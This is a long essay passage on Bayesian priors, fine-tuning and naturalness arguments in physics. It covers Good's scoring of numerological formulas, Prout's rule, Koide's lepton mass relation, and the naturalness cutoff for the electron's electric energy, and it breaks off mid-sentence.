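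Fowlie replied in 2026 that probabilities can express ignorance, as with the unknown digit of pi. On his view, we can have credences without chances, but when we know a chance, our credence should match it. Suppose we know that a computer program prints a 1 in a fraction $f$ of its runs, and we know nothing else that would help us predict the next run. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti then implies that our credence that the next run will print a 1 should equal $f$.

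So a fine-tuning argument needs a prior, but it doesn't need a random mechanism. The physicist with the uniform prior and the physicist with the log-uniform prior can both say they are expressing ignorance, yet in the example at the start of this section their Bayes factors differ by a factor of more than 7 billion.

In his 2018 paper, Fowlie held that people with the same knowledge should use the same prior, but conceded that a given state of knowledge might not have a unique prior. He was reassured that evidence often brings people with different priors into agreement. This works well for a coin, where each toss is new evidence about its bias. But a constant of nature has only one value, and measuring it more precisely won't show which of two physicists with different priors had the better one.

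In *What Naturalness Measures*, published in June 2026, the physicist Stefano Profumo argues that no measurement can establish a uniquely correct prior for the constants of our universe, because we observe only one universe. He considers the objection that physicists assign probabilities to the arrangements of molecules in a gas, which nobody observes one by one. He answers that the laws of motion single out a distribution for the molecules and that experimenters can test it on many samples of gas, but that neither is true of the constants.

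Profumo would keep the part of naturalness that needs no prior, which is how sensitively an observable quantity $O$ depends on a parameter $x$:

$$\Delta = \left|\frac{\partial \ln O}{\partial \ln x}\right|$$

If $\Delta$ is 50, raising $x$ by 0.1% changes $O$ by about 5%. A measurement of $O$ therefore determines $x$ very precisely. Profumo objects only to the further claim that the value of $x$ was improbable.

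He shows the difference with the axion, a hypothetical particle that may make up dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together. In many models the number of axions is roughly proportional to the square of an angle in the early universe. The sensitivity is therefore about 2, whether the angle is 1 radian or 0.003. But if every angle is equally likely, the probability of one as small as 0.003 is only about one in a thousand, which the sensitivity does not reveal.

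The sensitivity also depends on the choice of parameters. In another dark-matter model, the amount of dark matter depends on how close the masses of two particles are. Profumo gets a sensitivity of about 1.3 if the parameter is the fractional difference between the masses, and about 48 if it is the mass of the heavier particle. He prefers the masses for a technical reason, and he argues that the general form of the dependence, such as a power law or an exponential, stays the same under any legitimate change of parameters.

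I think his case against a uniquely correct prior succeeds, but it doesn't show that all priors are equally good.

A prior concentrated around $10^{-14}$ would need some reason for that number, while a prior based on how parameters behave in successful theories already has a reason behind it. A physicist deciding how far to trust a theory needs a credence, which sensitivity alone can't provide.

### What physicists know about small numbers

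Fowlie uses a falling object to show how background knowledge can guide a prior. He takes four measurements of how far the object has moved after different times, and compares two laws:

$$s = ut + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = ut + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + ct^3$$

The extra term allows the acceleration to change with time. If the prior for $c$ is a bell curve with a width of 50 metres per second cubed, the measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1. If the width is far below 1, they favour neither law. Fowlie advises asking what the extra term represents. If it represents a drift in the strength of gravity, the prior should be narrow, because we already know any drift must be small. A wide prior makes sense if the object is a sheet of paper, since fluttering could change its acceleration considerably.

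Physicists have some comparable knowledge about constants. Hossenfelder notes in *Screams for Explanation* that factors of about 100 easily arise from powers of $2\pi$, which are common in integrals over volumes. Five factors of $2\pi$ multiply to nearly 10,000, so a constant of $10^{-4}$ may be small only because it has five of them in a denominator. A constant of $10^{-10}$ would require twelve or thirteen.

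Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, went further in the 1930s and distrusted any fundamental constant that was very large or very small. The grounds for this are weak. Fowlie considers the idea that constants are solutions to a deeper theory's equations, and that such solutions are more likely to be near 1. He finds this plausible but possibly circular. Hossenfelder points out that mathematics contains numbers of every size. For example, the sporadic groups, which are exceptional structures in algebra, have from about 8,000 to about $10^{54}$ elements.

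It helps more to know how a small number arises. Some are small on their own, and others are what remains when two large numbers almost cancel. Suppose a theory contains two independent quantities, $X$ and $Y$, and they turn out to agree to one part in $10^{10}$. If both have a uniform prior from zero up to the same limit, the probability of such close agreement is about $10^{-10}$, whatever the limit. If both have a log-uniform prior over the same 40 factors of ten, the probability is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. So the log-uniform prior, which made a small parameter unsurprising, makes a close cancellation even more surprising than the uniform prior does. (Fowlie's 2026 calculation for the Higgs boson's mass scale also uses log-uniform priors, and still produces an enormous Bayes factor.)

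This result assumes that $X$ and $Y$ are independent and that they, rather than their difference, are the theory's basic parameters. If the difference is the basic parameter, it can have a log-uniform prior, and the puzzle goes away. Much of the disagreement about naturalness is about whether physicists are entitled to treat $X$ and $Y$ as independent basic parameters in a particular case.

Around 1980, the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a parameter should be allowed to be very small only if setting it to zero would add a symmetry to the theory. Physicists now call such a parameter technically natural. The reason for the rule involves quantum corrections, which are the amounts that interactions with other particles and fields add to a parameter. These corrections respect the theory's symmetries, so if the parameter were zero and the symmetry exact, they could not move it away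 from zero. When the parameter is not zero, any correction must therefore be proportional to it.

If a symmetry protects a parameter that starts at $10^{-10}$, the correction might only move it to $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Without the symmetry, the correction could be 0.01 whatever the starting value, and the total would be $10^{-10}$ only if the starting value cancelled the correction to about eight digits.

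For a protected parameter, nothing has to cancel, so something like a log-uniform prior is reasonable. Fowlie similarly argues that a small protected parameter is more plausible beforehand because it could come from the details of whatever breaks the symmetry, but he sees no reason to build this preference into the prior for every theory. The test also does not explain why the parameter is small. The electron's mass passes the test, for instance, but nobody knows why the electron has the mass it has. Profumo stresses that the test does not imply that small numbers without a symmetry are improbable, a conclusion that requires the further argument about cancellation.

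### Why exact zero needs a prior of its own

A uniform prior gives no probability to a value of exactly zero, since it gives none to any exact value, and a log-uniform prior leaves zero out altogether. Pruss (2017), in *An unimpressive fine-tuning argument*, shows what is wrong with this. He invents a "flexi force" between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = k\,m_1 m_2 r$$

The universe would fall apart if the force's constant $k$ were too far above zero, and collapse if it were too far below. As far as anyone knows, $k$ is exactly zero. We could invent infinitely many forces like this, each with a constant that has to be extremely close to zero and is, and nobody would find that remarkable. The philosopher Pruss suggests that this is because we already give a high prior to any such force having zero strength, as part of our general preference for simpler theories.

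He thinks a few other values deserve the same treatment. If we measured a constant in natural units and got 2.000000, we would conclude it was probably exactly 2. We couldn't reach that conclusion from a uniform prior, because the probability of exactly 2 would start at zero and Bayes' rule would keep it there. Suppose we give exactly 2 a prior of 1% and spread the other 99% evenly between 0 and 10. The spread-out part gives a probability of $10^{-7}$ to a value within half a millionth of 2. The measurement would therefore shift the odds on exactly 2 from 99 to 1 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour.

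A commenter on Pruss's post warned against trusting whole numbers too much. Dirac's theory gives a value of 2 for the number that describes the strength of the electron's magnetism, but the measured value is 2.002319304361. Somebody who had measured 2.00 and concluded that the value was exactly 2 would have been wrong, though right to suspect a reason for its being so close to 2. The commenter thought that in such cases we are attracted to a plausible theory rather than to the number itself.

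Pruss leaves open why simpler theories should get a higher prior. Another commenter argued that mathematics requires it, because no distribution can be uniform over infinitely many whole numbers. On this argument, larger numbers must on average be less probable, and so must more complex theories. Pruss replied that this is irrelevant in practice, because it puts no constraint on the first $10^{10000}$ numbers. A prior could strongly favour numbers around $10^{100}$ and still meet the mathematical requirement.

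The flexi force's strength, $k$, is zero because physicists don't need such a force, so the zero requires no mechanism. A zero is more puzzling when the theory allows the term. Wells bases his paradox on the common assumption that a particle theory contains every term its symmetries allow, each with nonzero strength. The known symmetries allow the term containing the strong-force angle, so physicists want an explanation for the angle's value but not for $k$.

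### What an unlisted theory would predict

The example at the start of this section gave the small value a probability of one half under an unlisted theory, without saying where that figure came from. 4gravitons' *Assumptions for Naturalness*, a post on a physicist's blog, suggests a possible alternative to guessing. The author assumes that the final theory of physics will have no free dimensionless parameters. Physicists already know some theories with few or no such parameters, although these theories don't describe the real world. They appear to have parameters when seen only at energies below a cutoff, and physicists have some understanding of what values those parameters can take. If no known theory of this type gives the values we observe, we have a reason to doubt that an unlisted one would.

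The post applies this to the Higgs boson and concludes that a light Higgs with no new particles nearby would be impossible, not just improbable. But it concedes that the argument rests partly on ignorance, since theorists may not have searched hard enough or may not yet understand the candidate theories well enough. The argument therefore still involves probability, as an estimate of how good theorists are at thinking of new theories.

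The physicist Jacques Distler objected in the comments that the same style of argument, applied to the energy of empty space, would imply new physics at an energy where there isn't any. He still thought there ought to be new physics near the Higgs mass, but saw no reason to say there must be.

Fowlie's rule of thumb is that fine-tuning is a pressing problem only when we can readily conceive of a more natural theory. He admits that this sounds odd, because it means worrying only about problems whose solutions we can already imagine. But it makes sense in terms of credence, because if nobody can think of a mechanism that would force a constant to take its value, it is hard to justify giving such mechanisms a large share of the credence in unlisted theories.

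A poor estimate of that share may matter less than the choice of prior. Suppose that a tenth of the credence in an unlisted theory goes to theories that force the parameter below $10^{-10}$, and that the rest give the parameter the same prior as the known theory does. With the uniform prior, the Bayes factor is about 1 billion, compared with 5 billion when the share was a half. With the log-uniform prior, it is about 1.03. (It can't fall below 1 here, because the unlisted theories without a mechanism predict the value just as well as the known theory.) Cutting the share from a half to a tenth reduces the larger factor only fivefold, whereas switching to the log-uniform prior reduces it by about nine powers of ten.

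### The distance of the stars

A prior based on experience can also be wrong. If the Earth orbits the Sun, we see the stars from opposite sides of its orbit every six months, so they should appear to shift. Around 1600, nobody could detect this shift, called parallax. According to *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (2011), Brahe, the leading observer of the time, was certain that it was less than two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. Copernicans had to say that the stars were too far away for the shift to be seen. Brahe calculated that this would put them at least 700 times as far away as Saturn, the most distant planet then known, according to the Vatican Observatory's *Was Tycho Brahe Inspired by St Augustine*. In his own system the Earth stood still, so he expected no parallax and could place the stars much closer.

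Hossenfelder's *Screams for Explanation* treats this as an early naturalness argument that failed. Astronomers assumed, without a probability distribution to justify it, that the stars should be about as far from the planets as the planets are from one another. The farthest planet they knew was only about 25 times as far from the Sun as the nearest. An astronomer generalising from this might have given a probability of one in a thousand to the stars being more than 700 times as far away as Saturn. He would then have counted the missing parallax as evidence of 1,000 to 1 against a moving Earth. With a log-uniform prior from 1 to a million times Saturn's distance, the probability would have been about 0.53, and the evidence only about 2 to 1.

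Brahe's better objection concerned the sizes of the stars. Stars look like small discs to the naked eye, and the farther away a disc is, the larger it must be to look the same size. Brahe put the apparent width of a third-magnitude star, a moderately faint one, at one arcminute. Such a star would be about as wide as the Earth's orbit if it were 700 times as far away as Saturn. If the Earth were at rest and the stars were nearby, their sizes would be much closer to those of the Sun and planets. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) reports that Brahe thought the giant stars absurd. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli, who analysed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus in 1651, considered the sizes of the stars one of the few decisive arguments on either side.

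Galileo answered in 1624 that stars looked much smaller through a telescope. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) explains why this didn't shrink the giant stars that Copernicans needed. A star's minimum width, relative to the Earth's orbit, is its apparent width divided by the largest parallax that could have escaped notice. The telescope reduced the apparent widths, but it also let astronomers detect smaller parallaxes, by a similar factor, so the minimum width stayed about the same. Some Copernicans accepted the giant stars and said that no size was too great for an infinite creator.

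The discs turned out to be an illusion caused by light spreading out in the eye and the telescope. The stars' true apparent widths were far too small for anyone to see at the time, so Brahe's argument about size was good reasoning from a bad measurement. The mistaken expectation about distance cannot be blamed on a bad measurement. The nearest star beyond the Sun is roughly 28,000 times as far away as Saturn. The distances between stars depend on how gas collects and collapses within a galaxy, and astronomers could have learned nothing about that from the spacing of six planets around one star.

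## Particle masses that match simple formulas

The line of latitude at 29.9792458 degrees north crosses the Great Pyramid of Giza, and its digits match the speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second. The pyramid is about 0.2 kilometres wide and the distance from pole to pole is about 20,000 kilometres, so a random line of latitude has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it. Even so, the match is not a good reason to conclude that the builders knew the speed of light.

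The blog post *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences* counts the matches of this sort that someone could have found. Its example uses 50 famous places and 25 famous constants. Moving the decimal point and choosing a direction from the equator or from Greenwich turns each constant into about eight lines on the map, which gives 200 lines and 10,000 pairs of a place and a line. If each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is about 9.5%. People also look for coincidences in heights, dates and distances. With ten such categories, each as large as this one, the chance of at least one match is about 63%.

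This explanation works because any of the places could have been paired with any of the numbers. The post argues that a five-digit match between the gravitational constant and the coordinates of Isaac Newton's birthplace would be much harder to dismiss, because only a few dozen pairs link a physicist to a constant in that way. Two independent matches of that kind would be even harder to dismiss.

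Physicists who look for a formula behind a measured constant have the same problem as the pyramid enthusiasts. There are so many constants and formulas that some can match by chance.

### How many short formulas there are

In 1951 the *Physical Review* printed a two-sentence note by Friedrich Lenz. The note gave the best measurement at the time of the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, 1836.12 ± 0.05, and pointed out that this number coincides with $6\pi^5$, which is 1836.118.

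Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, estimated how surprising it should be when a simple formula matches a physical constant. They considered formulas that combine three numbers using two operations. The numbers come from a list of 14 (the digits 1 to 9, π, e and three other well-known constants), and the operations come from a list of seven, such as multiplying and raising to a power. This gives $14^3 \times 7^2$, or 134,456 formulas, although many have the same value. They match about 86% of three-digit numbers, so a neat formula for a constant known to three digits means very little. For five-digit numbers such as 1836.1, the share is only 1.2%, but adding a longer list of mathematical constants raises it to 42%.

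Suppose an unlisted theory would be certain to give the mass ratio some formula of this kind. A match with a 1.2% chance of arising by accident would then have a Bayes factor of about 83 in that theory's favour. But the mass ratios of other particles could also match a formula by accident. *Fundamental Physical Constants*, published by the US standards institute NIST, lists more than thirty mass ratios, although they are not all independent. With thirty independent five-digit numbers, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 30%, and the Bayes factor is only about 3.

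Some matches do follow from a theory. Amir and colleagues give the example of the formula for the heat that a perfectly black object radiates. It contains the number 40.802624638, which agrees with $2\pi^5/15$ to seven digits. Max Planck's theory of radiation explains the match, because one of its integrals gives exactly this factor. So a fifth power of π can arise from a physical theory.

### Good's score

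Counting formulas in this way treats $6\pi^5$ as no more natural than the base-7 logarithm of the golden ratio raised to the power e. The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the method of imaginary results, tried to do better in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology* (1990). His score for a formula is the number of digits it gets right minus a measure of its complexity.

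Lenz's formula differs from the measured ratio by about 1 part in 53,000. The logarithm of 53,000 to base 10 is 4.7, so Good credits the formula with 4.7 correct digits. (Working with logarithms lets him count fractions of a digit.)

To measure complexity, he asks how likely one would be to come across the formula if one assembled it at random from the materials of physics. He counted the whole numbers, the appearances of π and the operations in two 1985 articles on particle theory, leaving out the number 1 and the four basic operations of arithmetic. This gave 1,025 occurrences. The number 2 came up 327 times, 3 came up 138 times and squaring came up 104 times. He then ranked these items, partly by frequency but mainly by his own judgement, and gave the item of rank $r$ a probability of

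$$p_r = \frac{2}{(r+1)(r+2)}$$

In his ranking, 6 is sixth, raising to a power is seventh, π is ninth and 5 is thirteenth. For Lenz's formula, the four probabilities multiply to

$$\frac{1}{28} \times \frac{1}{36} \times \frac{1}{55} \times \frac{1}{105} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}800{,}000}$$

Good adjusts this figure in three ways. He doubles it, because $6 \times \pi^5$ and $\pi^5 \times 6$ are the same formula. He divides it by 8, because each of the numbers 6, π and 5 could have appeared as its reciprocal. Finally, he multiplies it by 3,672, which is twice the mass ratio, because only formulas with a value somewhere near 1,836 are serious competitors and he assumes that few random formulas give a value that large. The result is about 1 in 6,300, and the formula's complexity is the logarithm of 6,300, which is 3.8.

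The score is therefore 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9. Good regards the score as a rough guide to the logarithm of the odds that there is a reason for the match, and a logarithm of 0.9 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour. He applied the same method to six other formulas for the same ratio:

| Formula | Value | Correct digits | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the roots of $10x^2 - 136x + (137/136)^{5/6} = 0$ | 1836.34 | 4.0 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
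| $6\pi^5$ | 1836.118 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| $10^4/(2e)$ | 1839.39 | 2.8 | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| $137^2 \times 45/(10 \times 46)$ | 1836.10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |
| $1728 + 108$ | 1836 | 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 |
| $136 \times 135/10$ | 1836 | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| $137\pi \times \frac{5}{4} \Big/ \left[\frac{3}{14}\left(1 + \frac{2}{7} + \frac{4}{49}\right)\right]$ | 1836.1515 | 6.2 | 11.0 | −4.8 |

Only Lenz's formula has a positive score. The last formula is much more accurate, but it has so many parts that it gets the lowest score. Good published the fourth and fifth formulas himself in the 1960s, so his scoring doesn't favour his own work.

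The measured ratio is now 1836.152673426(32), where the digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last two places. Lenz's formula is off by about 0.035, roughly a million times the uncertainty, so it is not exact. Good already knew this when he scored it. He thought it might still be partly correct, meaning that an unknown theory might explain why it comes so close.

Lenz's formula seems unlikely to point to an undiscovered theory. Good's ranking relies heavily on personal judgement, so 8 to 1 is a small margin. For example, 720 and 136 don't occur in his two articles, yet he ranked them 22nd and 34th, ahead of 56, which occurs twenty times. The score also doesn't account for where masses come from. Most of the proton's mass comes from the strong force, while the electron's mass depends on how strongly the electron interacts with the Higgs field. A theory that explained Lenz's formula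 would have to connect these two sources of mass, and nothing in the formula suggests how.

### The neutron and the proton

The neutron is about 0.14% heavier than the proton, and Good had a formula for this difference:

$$\frac{m_n - m_p}{m_p} \approx \frac{136\,\alpha'}{720}$$

Here $\alpha'$ is a slightly adjusted version of α, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. The number 136 was prominent in a theory by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who tried to derive the constants of physics from general principles. There are 720 ways to order six objects, and Good hoped that a theory of symmetry might explain this number.

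Good didn't use his score for this formula. Instead, he estimated its prior probability from four separate judgements:

- a probability of 1/3 for dividing by the proton's mass, when the neutron's mass or the average of the two would have done about as well
- between 1/10 and 1/4 that 136 is a fundamental number in physics
- between 1/20 and 1/10 that the number on the bottom is a whole number for some unknown reason
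- between 1/20 and 1/5 that this whole number is 720, given that it lies between 600 and 800.

These multiply to between 1/12,000 and 1/600. To be cautious, he divided both figures by three for the version with $\alpha'$, which gave a prior between 1/36,000 and 1/1,800.

The formula predicts 0.00137841336, and the best measurement available to Good was 0.001378416(6). Good assumed that, if the formula had no basis, the ratio of the measured value to the predicted one was equally likely to fall anywhere between one whole number and the next. The ratio was within 2 parts in a million of 1, with an uncertainty of 4.4 parts in a million, which gives a Bayes factor of 83,000. Good multiplied this by the prior odds and got odds of between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in favour of his formula.

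Most of the Bayes factor of 83,000 comes from the adjustment to α. Good's reason for the adjustment was that α equals the speed of the electron in a hydrogen atom divided by the speed of light, and relativity has an alternative measure of speed that is easier to add up. With α itself, the formula misses the measurement by 4.4 standard errors, and the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of only about 5. Dividing the prior by three to account for the adjustment does little to offset that increase.

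Good found further support in six other pairs of particles. Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks, and a neutron has a down quark where a proton has an up quark. The six pairs differ in the same way. In most of them, the proportional difference in mass was close to a whole number times the one for the neutron and proton, for example 47.95 ± 0.055 times or 2.974 ± 0.048 times. Together the six pairs contributed a Bayes factor of 211.

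Good left out another pair, whose particles contain the much heavier bottom quark. Their figure was 0.26 ± 0.15. The nearest whole number is zero, but he thought it unlikely that the two particles had exactly the same mass. Without zero, the next candidate is 1, and his method then gives odds of about 70,000 to 1 against. He argued that the rule might apply only to lighter quarks, and he doubted the measurement because it came from a single experiment. Both points are reasonable, but he raised them after seeing that the number didn't fit.

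Better measurements have since ruled out the formula for the neutron and proton. The accepted value in 2006 was 0.00137841918(46), about 13 standard errors from Good's prediction. The 2022 value on the NIST list is 0.00137841946(40), about 15 standard errors from the prediction.

The formula is still accurate to about 4 parts in a million, so one could argue that it is a good approximation to some deeper law. However, Good included α because he believed that electromagnetism alone caused the difference between the two masses. Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues (2014) found in *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference* that this is wrong.

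The researchers replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points and numerically solved the equations of the strong force and electromagnetism on it. Statistical noise can easily hide the small effect of electromagnetism, so they ran some simulations with electromagnetism switched off and others with it at more than ten times its real strength, then interpolated to the real strength. They calculated that the neutron is heavier than the proton by 1.51 ± 0.28 MeV (million electronvolts), which agrees with the measured 1.29 MeV. The down quark's greater mass than the up quark's contributes +2.52 MeV to this difference, and electromagnetism contributes −1.00 MeV.

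Electromagnetism alone would make the proton heavier than the neutron. If α were zero, the neutron would outweigh the proton by more than it does now, whereas Good's formula would give them equal masses. The formula also leaves out the quark masses, on which the difference mainly depends. *The neutron-proton mass difference* (Romiti, 2022) reports a separate grid calculation with a result of 1.73 ± 0.69 MeV, which is less precise than the first but consistent with it.

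Good applied Bayes' rule correctly, but his prior was too high. He judged how natural 136 and 720 were after he knew they gave the right answer, and he gave too little weight to all the other formulas he would have found equally convincing. With a prior of one in a million, a Bayes factor of 83,000 would have left odds of 12 to 1 against the formula.

### Atomic weights close to whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and that all elements are therefore made of hydrogen. The evidence at the time was weak. Good tested the idea on 49 atomic weights from a 1960 table and found that 27 of them were within 0.1 of a whole number. If the decimals were random, each weight would have a one in five chance of being that close, so we would expect 9.8 such weights. The probability of getting 27 or more by chance is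 about 1 in 16 million.

Prout's rule is still false. Chlorine, in the same table, has an atomic weight of about 35.5. But it would have been a mistake to discard the rule because of the exceptions. Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its protons and neutrons, which have almost the same mass, so the weight of a single atom is close to a whole number. The weights of elements depart from whole numbers mainly because many elements are mixtures of atoms with different numbers of neutrons. Nuclear binding energy and the slightly greater mass of the neutron compared with the proton also cause small departures.

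Good recommends testing a "smudged" version of such a rule, in which the numbers are close to whole numbers for some reason but need not be exactly whole. On the 1960 data, the exact rule fails immediately, but the smudged one does extremely well.

Lenz's formula can also be treated as approximate, but it concerns only one number. Prout's rule is just as short and applies to 49 numbers, so it is much harder to find by searching. Even if someone had tried a thousand rules of this kind, the chance that one of them would fit as well by accident is about 1 in 16,000. Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen also matched several wavelengths at once. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with his theory of the atom, after a colleague showed him the formula.

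### Koide's formula

The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau. Physicists call the three of them charged leptons, and the standard model leaves their masses as free parameters. According to Rivero and Gsponer (2008), in *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*, the physicist Yoshio Koide came across a simple relation between these masses at the end of 1981, while working on models in which leptons and quarks have smaller parts:

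$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + m_3}{\left(\sqrt{m_1} + \sqrt{m_2} + \sqrt{m_3}\right)^2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Here $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the masses of the electron, the muon and the tau. The left side would be 1/3 if the three masses were equal, and it would approach 1 if one mass were far larger than the others. The value 2/3 is exactly halfway between these limits. Robert Foot described the formula geometrically in *A note on Koide's lepton mass relation* (1994). If the square roots of the masses are the coordinates of an arrow in three-dimensional space, the formula means that the arrow makes an angle of exactly 45 degrees with the direction in which all three coordinates are equal. Most other fractions would not give a special angle.

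Physicists knew the electron and muon masses very precisely, so Koide could use the formula to predict the tau mass. The prediction was 1776.97 MeV, but the measured value at the time was 1784.2 MeV, more than two standard deviations higher. When he wrote up the formula again in 1983, he added a correction term to make it fit the measurement.

The measurement turned out to be wrong, so the correction term was no longer needed. *Overview of tau lepton physics at a super tau-charm facility* (2026) reports that the uncertainty was 3 to 4 MeV until 1992, when the BES experiment in Beijing used 14 collision events to measure the mass as 1776.9 MeV, with an error of about 0.5 MeV. The most precise experiments in a table by HFLAV (2023), a group that combines particle measurements, give values between 1776.6 and 1777.1 MeV. The most precise result is 1777.09 ± 0.14 MeV, from *Measurement of the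 τ-lepton mass with the Belle II experiment* (2023). The Particle Data Group (2025) average is 1776.93 ± 0.09 MeV. Saad (2026), in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations*, gives the formula's prediction as 1776.969 MeV, which is less than half a standard error from that average.

Koide (2018), in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*, stresses that he did not design the formula to fit the observed masses, and in any case no search through formulas in 1981 could have used digits that nobody had measured yet. We can estimate how strongly the successful prediction supports the formula. A physicist in 1983 who accepted the measured tau mass of 1784.2 ± 3.5 MeV would have given today's value a probability of about 0.013 per MeV. Koide's formula, with today's measurement error, gives it about 4 per MeV. The Bayes factor is therefore about 300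 in favour of the formula. If she had given the formula odds of 1 to 10,000 in 1983, she should now give it odds of about 1 to 33.

This calculation assumes that she had singled out Koide's formula in advance. If physicists had published a few hundred formulas that each predicted a slightly different tau mass, one of them would probably have succeeded, and it would be the one that people remember. Ferruccio Feruglio, in *Pieces of the Flavour Puzzle* (2015), thinks the chance of finding some simple relation this accurate is fairly high. He gives an example of his own:

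$$\frac{\left|m_3 + \omega m_1 + \omega^2 m_2\right|}{m_1 + m_2 + m_3} = \frac{11}{12}$$

Here $\omega$ is the complex number $e^{2\pi i/3}$, a cube root of 1. With the measured masses, the left side is 0.91671, compared with 0.91667 for 11/12. This relation predicts a tau mass about 0.9 MeV too low, which is ten times the current measurement uncertainty, so it fits much less well than Koide's. But the 1992 measurement would not have ruled it out. Feruglio also chose the relation knowing the accurate tau mass, which was not yet available to Koide.

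### Why physicists have not accepted it

The main objection to Koide's relation is that it holds for pole masses, the masses that experimenters measure for free particles. If a deeper theory produced the relation, we would expect it to hold instead for running masses at some high energy. Running masses are the masses in a theory's equations, and quantum corrections make them change slightly with the energy at which one applies the theory.

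The left side of the formula would stay the same if the corrections changed all three masses by the same percentage, but electromagnetic corrections affect lighter particles more. At an energy of 91,000 MeV, a common reference point in particle physics, they lower the electron's mass by about 4.4%, the muon's by 2.6% and the tau's by 1.6%. *A remark on the Koide relation for quarks* (2011) reports that the left side is then about 0.19% larger than 2/3. Feruglio notes that this puts the predicted tau mass off by about 20 MeV, roughly a hundred times the experimental error.

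Koide says that, from a theoretical point of view, the measured masses should never satisfy his formula. Another effect could cancel the electromagnetic corrections, but that cancellation would also need an explanation.

Unlike Prout's rule, which extended from one element to the next, Koide's formula has also not extended convincingly to other particles. Quark masses are much less certain than lepton masses, which makes loose fits easier to find. Rivero and Gsponer applied an inverted form of the formula to all six quarks together. They got 1.572 where it requires 1.5, and called the 5% agreement quite good. They add in a footnote that a colleague had noticed that 1.572 is very close to π/2. The value is within 0.1% of π/2, a much closer match than to 1.5, although π/2 has nothing to do with Koide's formula.

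Physicists are still looking for a theory behind Koide's formula. *A Texture of Leptons for the Koide and Alikhanov relations* (Strumia, October 2026) comb  ines it with a new formula that I. Alikhanov had proposed for neutrinos, the very light, electrically neutral relatives of the charged leptons. In Alikhanov's formula, a certain combination of measured neutrino mass differences equals the square root of 2, or 1.4142. The measured value is 1.4181. Amir and colleagues could match most three-digit numbers with short formulas, so by their standards an agreement of 0.3% is not impressive.

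Strumia looked for simple tables of numbers, called textures, that reproduce both formulas and the measured mixing between types of neutrino. He found some that work reasonably well, but he selected one of them from a few thousand similar candidates. He thanks ChatGPT and Claude for exploring many textures. He calls the textures for Koide's formula contrived and says nobody has yet found a physical mechanism that produces them.

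Saad then searched more systematically and found 400 combinations of textures compatible with the data. Because so many fit, the fit of any particular one is hardly evidence for it. But the combinations differ in some of their predictions about neutrinos, so future experiments could eliminate many of them.

Measuring the tau mass more precisely would be a simpler test of Koide's formula itself. The formula predicts this mass from the electron and muon masses, which are so well known that the prediction has almost no uncertainty. If experimenters reduced the error on the measured tau mass from 0.09 to 0.01 MeV and the average stayed at 1776.93 MeV, the prediction would be off by about four standard errors.

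## Small numbers that did mark the limit of a theory: electron, pion and charm quark

Some small numbers are more useful than Koide's formula because physicists can use them to calculate an energy below which something new should appear. Koide's formula, even if it is exact, doesn't indicate where to look for the theory behind it.

Suppose physicists trust a theory up to a cutoff $\Lambda$ and want to know the mass $m$ of one of its particles. Quantum corrections from every energy below the cutoff add to the mass, and for some particles the total grows with the square of the cutoff:

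$$m^2 = m_0^2 + k\Lambda^2$$

Here $m_0^2$ is the value before the corrections, and $k$ is a number given by the theory. Suppose $k = 0.01$ and the measured mass is 1 GeV (a billion electronvolts, or 1,000 MeV). With a cutoff of 10 GeV, the correction is 1 GeV², which equals the square of the measured mass, so nothing has to cancel. With a cutoff of 1,000 GeV, the correction is 10,000 GeV², so $m_0^2$ has to be −9,999 GeV², which cancels the correction to one part in 10,000.

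Such a close cancellation is improbable under both the uniform and the log-uniform prior if the two terms are independent. A physicist who accepts that will expect the theory to fail around 10 GeV, where new particles or forces change the correction. This prediction makes the argument easier to test than most fine-tuning arguments.

*Naturally Speaking* (Giudice, 2008) works through three cases in which new physics did appear below the calculated energy. Giudice wrote it shortly before the Large Hadron Collider started, when physicists were applying the same reasoning to the Higgs boson.

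### The electron's electric energy

Squeezing electric charge into a small ball takes energy, because the parts of the charge repel one another. For an electron of radius $r$ this energy is about $\alpha/r$, in units where the speed of light and the quantum constant $\hbar$ equal 1. Energy has mass, so the electric energy should be part of the electron's mass $m_e$. If it is no larger than the whole, then

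$$r > \frac{\alpha}{m_e} \approx 3 \times 10^{-15} \text{ metres}$$

That is more than three times the radius of a proton. Experiments have found no sign that the electron has any size, down to about $10^{-19}$ metres. At that radius the electric energy would be about 28,000 times the electron's mass, and something else would have to cancel nearly all of it.

In quantum theory, shorter distances correspond to higher energies. Hossenfelder, on her blog Backreaction (2016), gives the energy for this radius as about 70 MeV. Giudice adds that the electron's spin also gives it magnetic energy, which makes the problem worse. By his formula, the minimum radius is then about 25 times larger, which corresponds to an energy of only a few MeV.

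The new physics was the positron, a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Pairs of electrons and positrons briefly appear in the empty space around an electron. The original electron can annihilate with the positron of such a pair, leaving the pair's electron in its place. This spreads the charge over a larger region, and the largest corrections cancel. In the 1930s the physicist Victor Weisskopf calculated what remains:

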